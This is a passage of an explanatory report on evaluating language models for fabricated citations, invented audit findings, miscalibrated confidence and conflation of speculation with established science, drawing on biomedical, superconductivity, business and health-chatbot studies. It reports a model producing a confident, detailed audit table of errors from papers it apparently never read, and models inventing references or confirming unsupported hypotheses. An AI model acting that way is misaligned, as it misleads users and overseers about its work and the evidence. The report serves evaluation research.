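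References that match nothing also need checking, because some of them are real. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, inspected many such references from published papers by hand. The real ones had usually gone unmatched because the source was not an academic work or the software had misread the title.

Once a title matches, the tester still has to check the other details. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats whether a reference corresponds to a real record and whether its details agree with that record as separate questions. The distinction matters because a reader can usually find a real paper despite a wrong author or year, but cannot find an invented one. Neither check establishes that the paper supports the claim or that its findings are genuine, since people also write fake studies and models repeat them.

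### Twenty-six models and a missing reference

Topaz and colleagues applied this procedure to 26 models from eight developers, released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers in ten fields, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it in full. Repeated runs with two versions of the prompt produced 24,518 usable responses. The models could not search the web, so assistants that can may do better. The researchers counted any real paper as a success, even if it did not fit the passage.

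| Outcome | What it means | Share of responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title matches a real paper, and an identifier leads to that paper | 30.9 |
| Partial match | The title matches a real paper, but no identifier leads to it | 12.0 |
| Fabricated | The title matches no paper in the four indexes | 55.4 |
| Declined | The model refused to supply a reference | 1.7 |

Some of the partial matches combined details from two unrelated papers. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease, but the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

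The fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral that produced no verifiable references. This range needs careful interpretation because the rate is a share of all responses, including refusals, and Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time. Of the references Opus 4.8 supplied, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best by that measure, at about 13%, and Opus 4.8 came fourth, also behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The 10.2% figure is a fair measure of Opus 4.8 as an assistant, since a refusal does the user little harm, but the 21.3% figure is the relevant one for someone who already has a reference from it.

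Five of the models came out in 2026. The last column of the table gives the share of each model's references that were fabricated, calculated from the other figures where Topaz and colleagues do not report it.

| Model | Verifiable (%) | Partial match (%) | Fabricated (%) | Declined (%) | Fabricated, of references supplied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 3.5 | 18.5 | 0.3 | 19 |
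| Mistral Small | 10.8 | 17.7 | 71.4 | 0.0 | 71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8 | 9.4 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 15 |
| Grok 4.3 | 49.0 | 10.6 | 40.2 | 0.2 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 52.1 | 21 |

Together these five models fabricated 35.3% of their responses, compared with 55.4% for all 26 models, and got every field right in 31.8%, compared with 14.9%. The 2026 average depends heavily on Mistral Small, which produced about half of the group's fabrications. The other four together fabricated about 24% of their responses. The study includes none of the models released in autumn 2026, and its newest Google models are the Gemini 2.5 versions from spring 2025, so it is a poor guide to Gemini 4.

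Even verifiable references often listed the wrong authors. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. In most of the incorrect lists, the model gave the correct first author and invented the coauthors. Topaz and colleagues do not explain this pattern, but one plausible reason is that other papers often mention a study by its first author and "et al.", so the first author's name appears in training text far more often than the coauthors' names.

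Models that find real papers equally often can differ greatly in how accurately they cite them. The share of references that could be verified was 77.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Opus 4.6 named the authors correctly in 78.7% of them and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28.7%. As a result, Opus 4.6 got every field right in 54.6% of its responses, the best result in the study, compared with 19.9% for Sonnet 4.5. The scoring accepted author lists cut short with "et al.", so a model that usually names only one author has fewer chances to make a mistake, which could explain part of the gap.

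The choice of passages may have made the test harder than ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was one that Topaz and colleagues had earlier identified as fabricated, so the models may have had no real source to find. The team does not report the fabrication rate separately for the 19 passages that had cited a real source. The design did allow them to test whether models repeat fabrications already in print. The models rarely did, and were apparently making up new references. The titles in their responses had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the original fakes, and the identifiers matched 0.1% of the time.

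Other studies have found the problem outside biomedicine. *GhostCite* (2026) reports widespread fabrication in 375,440 references that 13 models generated across 40 fields. At the stricter pass mark, Naser's rate was 26.6% for research on language processing and AI but 50.1% for structural engineering. All ten models did worse when asked for recent papers than for classic ones. Naser suggests that both differences reflect how much text about the papers was in the training data. The models gave no references when the same questions did not ask for them, so the rates apply only to people who ask for references.

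### Invented references in published papers

Authors can check a model's references before they publish, so these rates don't show how many invented references reach readers. Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

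Zhao and colleagues searched for every title in a combined copy of two large indexes, which matched 95.1% of the references. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove references to non-academic sources and repair misread titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar. Some references remained unmatched even in papers from before ChatGPT, because of formatting errors and obscure journals, so they used the rate in those papers as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. The method therefore estimates the total number of hallucinated references but does not identify which ones are fake.

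| Collection | References checked (millions) | Excess in August 2025 (%) | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 | 0.39 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 | 0.21 | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 | 1.91 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 | 0.27 | 8,140 |

The unmatched rate was stable until late 2022, rose in 2023 and climbed fastest from the middle of 2024. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections contain 146,932 invented references from 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Most affected papers therefore look normal, with one or two invented references among dozens of real ones.

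The timing suggests that language models caused most of the increase, as does a correlation of 0.44 between signs of AI-assisted writing and unmatched references across arXiv subfields. But anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022 would also add to the excess. The last step can also make the count too low, because it accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. An invented reference that authors copy from one another would pass, and Zhao and colleagues found that entries known only from other papers' reference lists are becoming more common.

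Review catches few of these references. An estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references in arXiv submissions got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of those references remained.

A second audit, which Topaz and several of the same colleagues published as a letter in *The Lancet*, found far fewer fabricated references. It covered PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and, as The Decoder reported, flagged 4,046 of 97.1 million references as fabricated. That is about half of what Zhao and colleagues estimate for the same archive in one month. The totals probably differ mainly because the *Lancet* audit was much more selective. According to Practical Neurology, it left out references without a PubMed identifier, and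 the team estimated how many of its flags were right but not how many fabrications it had missed. Its total is best read as a minimum.

However, its trend agrees with that of the larger audit. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

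### An audit that found errors nobody had planted

Testers can also count invented details if they plant the errors that a model is asked to find. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) altered 150 academic papers on medicine and supply chains. They added a misspelling, a reversed claim (such as "fragile" in place of "robust") and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain") to each paper. They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, to find the errors in 60 of the papers. They gave it links, so it had to fetch the text itself.

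| Documents | Planted errors | Errors found | Share found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, one at a time | 6 | 3 | 50 |
| 10, in batches of 7 and 3 | 30 | 18 | 60 |
| 48, in six batches of 8 | 144 | 4 | 2.8 |

In the last condition, the model returned the table that the researchers had requested, with page numbers, the supposed original wording and an explanation for each error, and no warning that anything had gone wrong. The table listed phrases such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", which appear in none of the papers. For a paper where the planted phrase was "volcano dance", it listed "disco dance". Parekh and colleagues describe the invented findings as fluent and confident and conclude that their form does not distinguish them from the correct ones, although the researchers did not measure tone separately.

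They present the result as a collapse at large batch sizes, but acknowledge that the model may simply have failed to open the documents. That seems more likely, because a batch of eight is hardly larger than the batch of seven in which the model found 15 of 21 errors. Overload would make more sense if all six batches had been in one conversation. The experiment shows that a model can produce a complete and detailed report on documents it has apparently not read, but it can't show how often this happens, because it covers only one model, with one run per condition.

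### Whether fabricated answers look different

An invented reference has the same parts as a real one, and Gemini's invented findings filled the same columns as its sound ones. Studies that directly compare true and false answers have found only weak clues in the wording or the model's stated confidence, and they disagree about whether a given clue suggests a true or a false answer.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. The models hedged, with phrases such as "I think" or "might", in only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for answers without a hedge. Using the wording to tell right answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The prompt asked for concise answers,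 which may have discouraged hedging.

Each question also had a second version with a key detail missing, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about "this chief". The models asked for the missing detail about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. They hedged their wrong guesses about as often as their wrong answers to the complete questions. They mentioned that something was missing, or stated what they had assumed, in only 27 of 471 guesses.

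Stated confidence was hardly more informative in a test of legal references. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three models which article of a data-protection law covers a given matter, and allowed them to answer that they were unsure or that no such article exists. When asked directly for an article, the models were right at least 94% of the time for the European Union's law, but at most 40% of the time for the equivalent Saudi law. Their average stated confidence was 0.95 for correct responses and 0.91 for the citations that Alrajeh classes as fabricated, which usually gave the number of a real article on another subject. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would have let through 91.1% of the fabricated citations. Usage limits cut the test to 372 of the 720 planned responses, so the small difference in confidence is uncertain.

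*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) tested open models from the OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral families and asked each model how confident it was in its answers. The models reported higher confidence in fabrications than in true answers, with AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.36. The choice of questions may explain part of the conflict with the other studies. Mason and Anand compared common facts and surprising truths with questions about things that do not exist, such as a syndrome with a made-up name, so the models may have been reacting to the type of question. Answer length was a slightly better guide, with an AUROC of 0.63, because fabrications tended to be longer. No combination of text features scored above 0.70.

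A low confidence score may mostly indicate that the model is about to abstain. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that, on two sets of short factual questions, scores were near zero when models did not attempt an answer but high when they answered wrongly.

Language models have also been poor at telling a correct answer from a false version of it. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, pairs of answers to science questions, one correct and one with a subtle falsehood, such as "RNA" in place of "DNA". It picked the correct answer 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

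The best evidence that fabrications look different comes from comparing many references at once. Naser trained a classifier on 27 features of a reference's text, such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name. The classifier separated hallucinated references from real ones with an AUROC of 0.876, and averaged 0.834 on models whose references it had not seen in training. The hallucinated references listed slightly fewer authors on average (1.81 against 2.07) and were less likely to contain "et al." (5% against 22%).

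But the labels came from the stricter pass mark, so many of the "hallucinated" references were probably real papers with garbled details. The match score behind the labels also depended partly on the authors and year, which the classifier used as clues, so the classifier may have learned to recognise untidy references as much as nonexistent papers. Even if the differences are genuine, they help little in judging a single reference, because 78% of the real ones also lack "et al."

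## Testing whether a model separates established results from speculation

Testers can check for an invented reference by searching an index, but no index lists the status of scientific claims. An expert in the field has to decide whether a claim is established, contested, hypothetical or refuted, then read the model's answer closely to see which status it conveys. Few people can do this, and the work is slow. As a result, few such tests exist, and most of them measure only a proxy for status.

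### Why superconductivity suits the test

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance below a certain temperature. In ordinary superconductors, such as lead, vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs, and physicists have had a working theory of this since 1957. In 1986 they discovered superconductivity at much higher temperatures in the cuprates, a family of copper oxides in which the highest known superconducting temperature is about −140 °C. Forty years later, specialists still disagree about what binds the electrons in cuprates.

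Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, chose the cuprate literature to test whether language models understand a scientific literature as a specialist does. Some questions in the field have answers that everyone accepts, some have conflicting measurements, and some early experiments turned out to be misguided. It is often hard to tell these apart from a single paper, because a paper from 1990 can't mention a result that overturned it in 2000. Findings also differ between materials, so it is easy to mistake a property of one compound for a property of all cuprates. The literature is large but finite, so a panel of specialists can list nearly all of it.

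### Six systems and a blind panel

Twelve specialists wrote 67 questions. The answer to one is a number, the level of doping (the chemical adjustment that adds or removes electrons) at which a particular change in electronic structure occurs in the compound LSCO. Another is about the evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a doping level at which the material would switch from one kind of order to another at absolute zero. A good answer has to combine results from many experiments and mention the disagreements.

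To build a library, Guo and colleagues took 15 review articles that the specialists recommended, collected the papers those articles cite, and added 28 recent experimental papers, for a total of 3,279. A language model sorted these by title and abstract, and the team kept the 1,726 it classed as experimental.

Four of the six systems could search the web: ChatGPT with GPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5. NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions from documents the user supplies, and a custom retrieval system built on Gemini 1.5 Flash answered from the curated library. The custom system could also show figures from the papers. The team collected all the answers in early December 2024.

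Nine specialists then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. They gave each answer 0 (bad), 1 (acceptable) or 2 (good) separately for balanced perspective, factual comprehensiveness, succinctness and support by evidence. Two specialists also graded the images from the two systems that regularly supplied them. The analysis used a grade only if the same specialist had graded all six systems' answers to that question, so a strict grader could not put one system at a disadvantage. The blinding matters because Google, which makes NotebookLM, employs several of the authors.

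The balanced perspective criterion comes closest to testing whether a model separates established results from speculation. A good answer had to tell the reader about the different views where specialists disagree. But an answer could do that and still misstate how well supported a claim is, for instance by presenting a discredited idea and the leading one as if both were still viable.

The table gives p-values for the comparisons, meaning the probability of a difference at least that large if the two systems were equally good.

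| Criterion | NotebookLM against the four web systems | Custom system against the four web systems |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced perspective | below 0.0001 for all four | 0.003 to 0.54 |
| Comprehensiveness | below 0.001 for three, 0.03 for Gemini | 0.14 to 0.62 |
| Succinctness | 0.003 to 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.96 |
| Support by evidence | below 0.0001 for Claude, 0.01 to 0.04 for the others | 0.002 to 0.03 |

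NotebookLM scored higher than every web system on balance, comprehensiveness and evidence. Guo and colleagues also report a slight advantage for it on succinctness, but *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026), Google's account of the same study, describes it as the least succinct of the six systems.

The case for the custom system is much weaker, although Guo and colleagues conclude that both curated systems outperformed the others. Its balance scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of ChatGPT and Gemini, and its comprehensiveness scores from those of all four web systems. Its evidence scores differed from those of all four, but it probably ranked below ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini. I infer this because every comparison used the same questions and graders, and NotebookLM, which scored highest for evidence, had a far clearer lead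 over the custom system (a p-value of about 0.0000002) than over those three.

The curated library may not be the only reason NotebookLM's answers were balanced. Guo and colleagues had instructed NotebookLM to summarise the major points of view and to prefer experimental sources, whereas the published example questions ask only for experimental references, links and a concise answer. NotebookLM could also read 961 papers that were not freely available, which the team had obtained from publishers. Its advantage could come from the selection of sources, the access to closed papers, the instruction, or some combination, and the experiment has no condition that separates these.

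### Speculation in an authoritative tone

Guo and colleagues report that the specialists who graded the answers consistently observed, in their written comments, that the models conflated speculative claims with accepted consensus. This is the study's most direct evidence on whether models separate the two, but no criterion scored it. The answers also tended to sound authoritative, so even small inaccuracies could mislead a non-specialist. The models did well on questions with a definite numerical answer, such as the one about LSCO, but could not tell the field's central theories from peripheral ones.

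The comments suggest how this happened. The web systems sometimes cited theoretical papers with speculative interpretations of an experiment, and repeated those interpretations without a caveat. They also relied on popular articles and unreviewed preprints. Venugopalan and Kim likewise associate mixing established and highly speculative theories with the systems that used the open web.

The specialists' comments don't show how common the fault is. They might have seen it in five answers or in fifty, and the comments give no figure for comparing systems. The comments still deserve weight, because few people are better qualified to notice the fault and the specialists read the answers blind. Guo and colleagues suggest that models conflate established facts with hypotheses because developers train them on unvetted internet text, but they presume this and did not test it.

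An annotated answer in the paper's supplement shows a related problem. The question was about the pairing symmetry of the cuprates, which describes how the binding between paired electrons depends on direction. In the simplest s-wave pairing the binding is the same in every direction, while in d-wave pairing it varies and vanishes along certain diagonals. NotebookLM correctly answered that the evidence strongly favours d-wave pairing. It added that researchers had proposed s-wave pairing for electron-doped cuprates (those with extra electrons), and that other evidence pointed to d-wave pairing in some of them too.

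The specialists marked the s-wave view as outdated. Early measurements had supported it, but later papers revised that conclusion, and those papers were in NotebookLM's library. The answer mentioned the contrary evidence but presented an early result and its later correction as two current opinions, so a student reading it would think the question was still open.

The answer presented a superseded claim as still contested, which is almost the opposite of the specialists' main complaint, that answers presented speculation as fact. It came from the system that scored highest for balance, and a grader who looked only for a range of viewpoints might well have given it full marks. The specialists sometimes found NotebookLM's display of competing views excessive, though they thought it could usefully warn students that much of the field is unsettled.

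The same answer contains a hallucinated claim that neutron scattering and specific-heat measurements showed equally strong pairing in all directions in one cuprate. The specialists pointed out that neutron scattering does not probe pairing symmetry, and none of the supplied references mention it. Two of the references are not about cuprates.

A system can also misjudge how well established a claim is because it has missed evidence. For the question about the quantum critical point, the specialists listed ten kinds of evidence that a full answer should include, and the best answers covered only a few. The systems had overlooked relevant papers in the library that never use the phrase "quantum critical point". A specialist would recognise the relevant measurements without that phrase. A system that searches by wording will tend to find papers that already interpret their results in terms of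 the hypothesis, and these may well be more favourable to it than the rest.

All these answers are almost two years old. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation is out of date, and some of the specialists had already noticed that newer models handled text better. The team also graded only first replies, and several specialists got better answers when they asked follow-up questions. The study therefore shows that the fault exists and what it looks like, but not how often it occurs in GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Repeating the test would require the same small group of people to grade hundreds of answers again.

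### Scoring one paper at a time

*Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, June 2026) came to a much more favourable conclusion about the same field. The researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked a model how far each of thousands of papers supports each of nine explanations of superconductivity and then combined the scores, rather than asking the model what physicists believe.

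The study started with 179,538 publications on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, about 17,937 papers in total. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and specialists refined the groups into nine mechanisms. These include electron–phonon coupling, the interaction between electrons and atomic vibrations that explains ordinary superconductors, and antiferromagnetic fluctuations, which are shifting patterns of magnetism. GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, then scored each paper from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive) on each mechanism. The prompt contained about 25 examples labelled by specialists, including some papers that support no mechanism.

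Only 5,446 papers, or 30%, scored above zero for any mechanism, and those papers supported an average of 1.79 mechanisms each. The scores trace a history that specialists would recognise. Electron–phonon coupling dominated the early literature. Support for antiferromagnetic fluctuations and for strong repulsion between electrons rose quickly after the discovery of the cuprates, and support for electron–phonon coupling increased after superconductivity was discovered in magnesium diboride in the early 2000s. The leading explanation also differed between families of materials, so the model had not applied one general belief to every paper.

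The two studies are compatible because their tasks differ so much in difficulty. A paper's position is usually clear from its abstract, which the model is given. Scoring the paper doesn't require knowing whether later work overturned it, whether the experiment was decisive, or how specialists received it. Mistakes in scoring also matter less, because random errors largely cancel over thousands of papers, though errors that all go in one direction would not. A user who asks about the state of the field gets a single answer, with no such averaging.

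Medical research provides some evidence that models can judge individual papers. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* compared models with specialists on papers about one possible microbial cause of cancer, chosen because it was unconfirmed and the evidence conflicted. As the title indicates, the models could match the specialists. But the study covers only one hypothesis. The researchers suggest also testing models on nearly confirmed links, including papers that challenge them, to see whether a model's prior knowledge affects its appraisal.

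A sum of such judgements measures how much support an idea has had in print, which is different from its status. A refuted idea keeps all the papers that once supported it. Cheng and colleagues try to allow for influence and for the quality of evidence with a reweighted score:

$$O_i^* = Z \, O_i \, C_i \, \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} e^{-0.05\,(2026-t_j)}$$

Here $O_i$ is the original score of paper $i$, $C_i$ is its number of citations, $N_i$ is the number of kinds of evidence it uses, $t_j$ is the year researchers introduced the technique behind kind $j$, and $Z$ is a scaling constant. A technique from 2006 counts 37% ($e^{-1}$) as much as one from 2026, and a technique from 1966 counts 5% as much.

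One effect of the reweighting shows the risk of treating the result as scientific consensus. For superconductivity in pure elements, the reweighting moves support away from electron–phonon coupling and towards other mechanisms. Electron–phonon coupling is the textbook explanation for elements such as lead, and it is no less established because the experiments supporting it used old techniques. The formula discounts those experiments, which may be enough to explain the shift. Cheng and colleagues instead see the shift as a sign that weighting can bring out emerging reinterpretations.

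To check how reliable the scoring was, Cheng and colleagues repeated it on 50 random papers from the set. They reworded the prompt and the abstracts, varied the randomness of the model's output, and tried other models. The average scores and the ranking of the mechanisms stayed much the same, and changing the model made the largest difference.

This is evidence that the scores are stable, but it does not show that they are accurate, because nobody compared them with specialists' scores for the same papers. All five models in the check came from OpenAI and could share the same mistakes. If 30% of the 50 papers support any mechanism, as in the full set, the check included only about 15 such papers, with around 27 scores above zero spread over nine mechanisms. Rare mechanisms may have appeared once or not at all.

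Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully distinguish a paper's factual findings from its interpretations, or register whether one paper cites another to support it or to criticise it. They present the method as a way to organise a large literature and leave it to physics research to settle which claims are correct. Their result therefore does little to address the cuprate specialists' worry that a model repeats interpretations as findings.

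### Published hypotheses that the data did not support

Whether a model can tell a proposal from a result is easier to test when researchers write down their hypotheses in advance and then report whether the data supported them. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, collected 719 such hypotheses from 127 articles published since 2021 in nine marketing and management journals. They asked ChatGPT ten times, with the same prompt, whether each hypothesis was true or false, and compared its answers with the articles' findings. They tested GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. Both were the free versions, according to Washington State University's *AI gets a D*.

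GPT-3.5 was right 76.5% of the time and GPT-5 mini 80%. These figures look respectable until one allows for guessing. Someone who tosses a coin gets half of all true-or-false questions right, so a score of 80% is

$$\frac{0.80-0.50}{1-0.50} = 0.60$$

or 60% of the way from chance to a perfect score. Cicek and colleagues report this corrected figure and call it barely a D.

Even that overstates the model's ability, because it hardly ever answered "false". On the hypotheses that the data had not supported, GPT-3.5 was right 13.6% of the time and GPT-5 mini 16.4%, while random guessing would be right about half the time. Cicek and colleagues conclude that the model has a strong tendency to confirm whatever statement it is given.

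These numbers also limit the share of hypotheses, $u$, that can have been unsupported. Even if GPT-5 mini judged every supported hypothesis correctly, it was wrong on 83.6% of the unsupported ones, so its overall accuracy would be $1 - 0.836u$. For this to equal 80%, $u$ must be about 0.24, and any mistakes on the supported hypotheses would make $u$ smaller. At least 76% of the hypotheses were therefore supported, and a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76%. If the baseline is that program rather than a coin toss, GPT-5 mini got at most about a sixth of the way from the baseline to a perfect score. GPT-3.5 may have done no better than the program.

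GPT-5 mini was right all ten times for 72.9% of the hypotheses, wrong all ten times for 13.9%, and changed its answer on the remaining 13.2%. Cicek and colleagues emphasise that more than a quarter of the hypotheses got at least one wrong answer, and treat this as a sign of inconsistency, but that group includes the 13.9% that the model consistently got wrong. Asking the same question several times, as they advise managers to do, would therefore expose only the answers that change.

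The model did worst on hypotheses that an effect depends on some condition, such as the type of customer, averaging 7.35 right answers out of ten. It did best on hypotheses that one thing affects another through an intermediate step, averaging 9.29. Cicek and colleagues attribute the difference to weak conditional reasoning. But the model nearly always answered "true", so it could also have scored lower on conditional hypotheses because they are more often unsupported. The paper does not report the share of unsupported hypotheses for each type.

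The experiment is also limited as a test of status because a study that finds no significant effect has not shown that the effect is absent. "Unsupported" therefore does not mean "false", and Cicek and colleagues concede that they can't verify either label. The most accurate reply to many of these questions would be "one study tested this and found no support for it", but the format did not allow that. Still, "true" is a worse answer than "false" here, because it presents a failed prediction as a finding. The test also used small or old models without giving them the articles. A stronger model that looked up the article might do far better.

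### Health questions designed to mislead

A patient may act on an answer that treats an untested therapy as a reasonable alternative to a proven one. In February 2025, researchers questioned five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) for an audit published in *BMJ Open*. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that each chatbot answered ten questions on each of five subjects (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), for a total of 250 answers. The researchers classed an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

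By that standard, 49.6% of the answers were problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly), according to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The raters paid particular attention to false balance, where an answer gives scientific and unscientific claims equal standing regardless of the evidence. Like NotebookLM's treatment of s-wave pairing, this confuses the status of claims. But the summary figures don't separate false balance from ordinary errors and omissions, so we can't tell how many of the 124 problematic answers contained it.

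The chatbots answered in a consistently confident tone, with few caveats. The only two refusals came from Meta AI. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. One possible reason is that models can repeat a large body of official guidance on vaccines and cancer, while advice on diet and sport mixes good studies with weak ones and a lot of marketing.

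The form of the question made a large difference. Open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers. Closed questions offered fixed responses, often with a single correct one. If a user asks which alternative therapies work for a disease, a model that lists five may include some with little evidence behind them, and the list format makes every entry look equally sound.

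The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated how common such answers are in ordinary use. The 49.6% therefore measures how chatbots from early 2025 responded to questions of this kind, not the chance that any given health answer is bad.

Several studies have since tested newer chatbots, but with different questions and criteria. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about a wrist injury and found at least one inaccurate or misleading statement in eight of them, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. It found none in the answers from ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity. No answer met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice.

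Chatbots rank differently on other subjects. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* tested five chatbots in April 2026 and rated Gemini best overall. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* examined 290 answers about vegetarian and vegan diets and found potentially harmful content from all five chatbots tested. The rate in the wrist study is much lower than in the *BMJ Open* audit, which could be because the models were better or because the questions were easier. A fair comparison over time would require asking current chatbots the original 50 questions.

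### Confidence labels from climate science

Climate reports already contain much of the labelling needed to test whether a model can tell established results from speculation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives many statements in its reports one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Under guidelines from 2010, each chapter's authors choose the level according to how much good evidence exists and how far specialists agree. A tester can remove the label from a sentence, ask a model to supply it, and grade the reply automatically.

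*ClimateX* (2023) built a set of such sentences from the panel's sixth assessment, and the researchers believed it was the first climate test for language models that deliberately probed uncertainty. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) used the same labels to test models that write out their reasoning, and found that too much reasoning made their calibration worse. Longer reasoning evidently doesn't help much when the answer depends on what the evidence is and how specialists regard it. Both tests predate the models of 2026.

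The labels come from large groups of specialists who were not trying to test language models, and they apply to exact sentences at a known date. Few other sources meet both conditions. But the IPCC largely leaves "very low confidence" statements out of its final reports, so the set has few examples of the claims that a model is most likely to overstate. A model that answered "high" most of the time could score quite well, just as always answering "true" did on the business hypotheses.

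The reports are also public, with each label printed beside its statement, so a model may have memorised the pairs in training, and one with web search can look them up. Reproducing the labels is useful to someone who wants to know the IPCC's view, but it doesn't show that the model could judge a claim nobody has labelled. The scale runs from weak to strong confidence and has no place for refuted or invented claims. A "low" label also doesn't show whether researchers disagree or have barely studied the question.

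### A scoring sheet

A test of status needs a list of exact claims, each with a dated status that specialists have agreed on. The tester puts a question to the model, and a grader who has not seen the true statuses records which status the answer gives each claim. Two graders are best, since the wording of an answer is often ambiguous. If possible, the question should not state the claim, because a model may simply confirm it, as GPT-5 mini did. If an answer doesn't mention a claim, the grader leaves that claim's row blank.

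Some confusions do more harm than others, so each needs its own penalty. The penalties below run from 0 for the right status to 4 for the worst mistakes, and are only a starting point for a general reader. The last column is for answers that report finding no trace of the claim.

| True status | Given as established | Given as contested | Given as hypothetical | Given as refuted | No trace found |
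|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Contested | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hypothetical | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Refuted | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Invented | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Guo and colleagues published enough answers to fill in a short sheet. The first four rows come from two answers by NotebookLM, and the last from an answer by the custom system. The specialists' annotations settle the status of the claims about s-wave pairing and neutron scattering. The other statuses are a plausible reading of the field, and a real test would need a panel to confirm them.

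| Claim | True status | Status in the answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuprates mainly have d-wave pairing | Established | Established | 0 |
| Electron-doped cuprates have s-wave pairing | Refuted | Contested | 2 |
| Neutron scattering showed pairing of equal strength in all directions in LSCO | Invented | Established | 4 |
| A quantum critical point causes the cuprates' unusual behaviour as metals | Contested | Contested | 0 |
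| A hidden "topological" order explains the critical behaviour of hole-doped cuprates (those with electrons removed) | Hypothetical | Hypothetical | 0 |

The total penalty is 6. An answer that called all five claims established would get a penalty of 14, and one that called them all contested would get 8. Three of the five rows are correct, but the total is only slightly better than that of calling everything contested, mainly because of the one invented measurement. Five claims are far too few to judge a system, but the comparison with a constant answer is useful at any size because it shows when a model expresses the same confidence about every claim.

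The penalty for each kind of error should depend on how the model will be used. A clinic might set the penalty for presenting a refuted treatment as established at 10 instead of 4. A researcher looking for ideas might be hurt more when the model calls an open hypothesis refuted, and could raise that penalty instead. The list should contain similar numbers of claims with each status, because if three-quarters of them are established, a model that calls everything established will score well. The tester should also report the average penalty for each status separately.

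## Testing whether warnings, limits and attributions are kept

In the superconductivity tests, specialists had to judge how well established each claim was. A tester can skip that step when the source already contains the judgement. A hoax paper may state that it is a hoax, a journal may retract an article, a trial report names the patients it covers, and a careful writer attributes an opinion to the person who holds it. The tester only has to check whether the answer includes this information. If it doesn't, the answer presents the claim as better established than the source does.

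### A disease invented for chatbots

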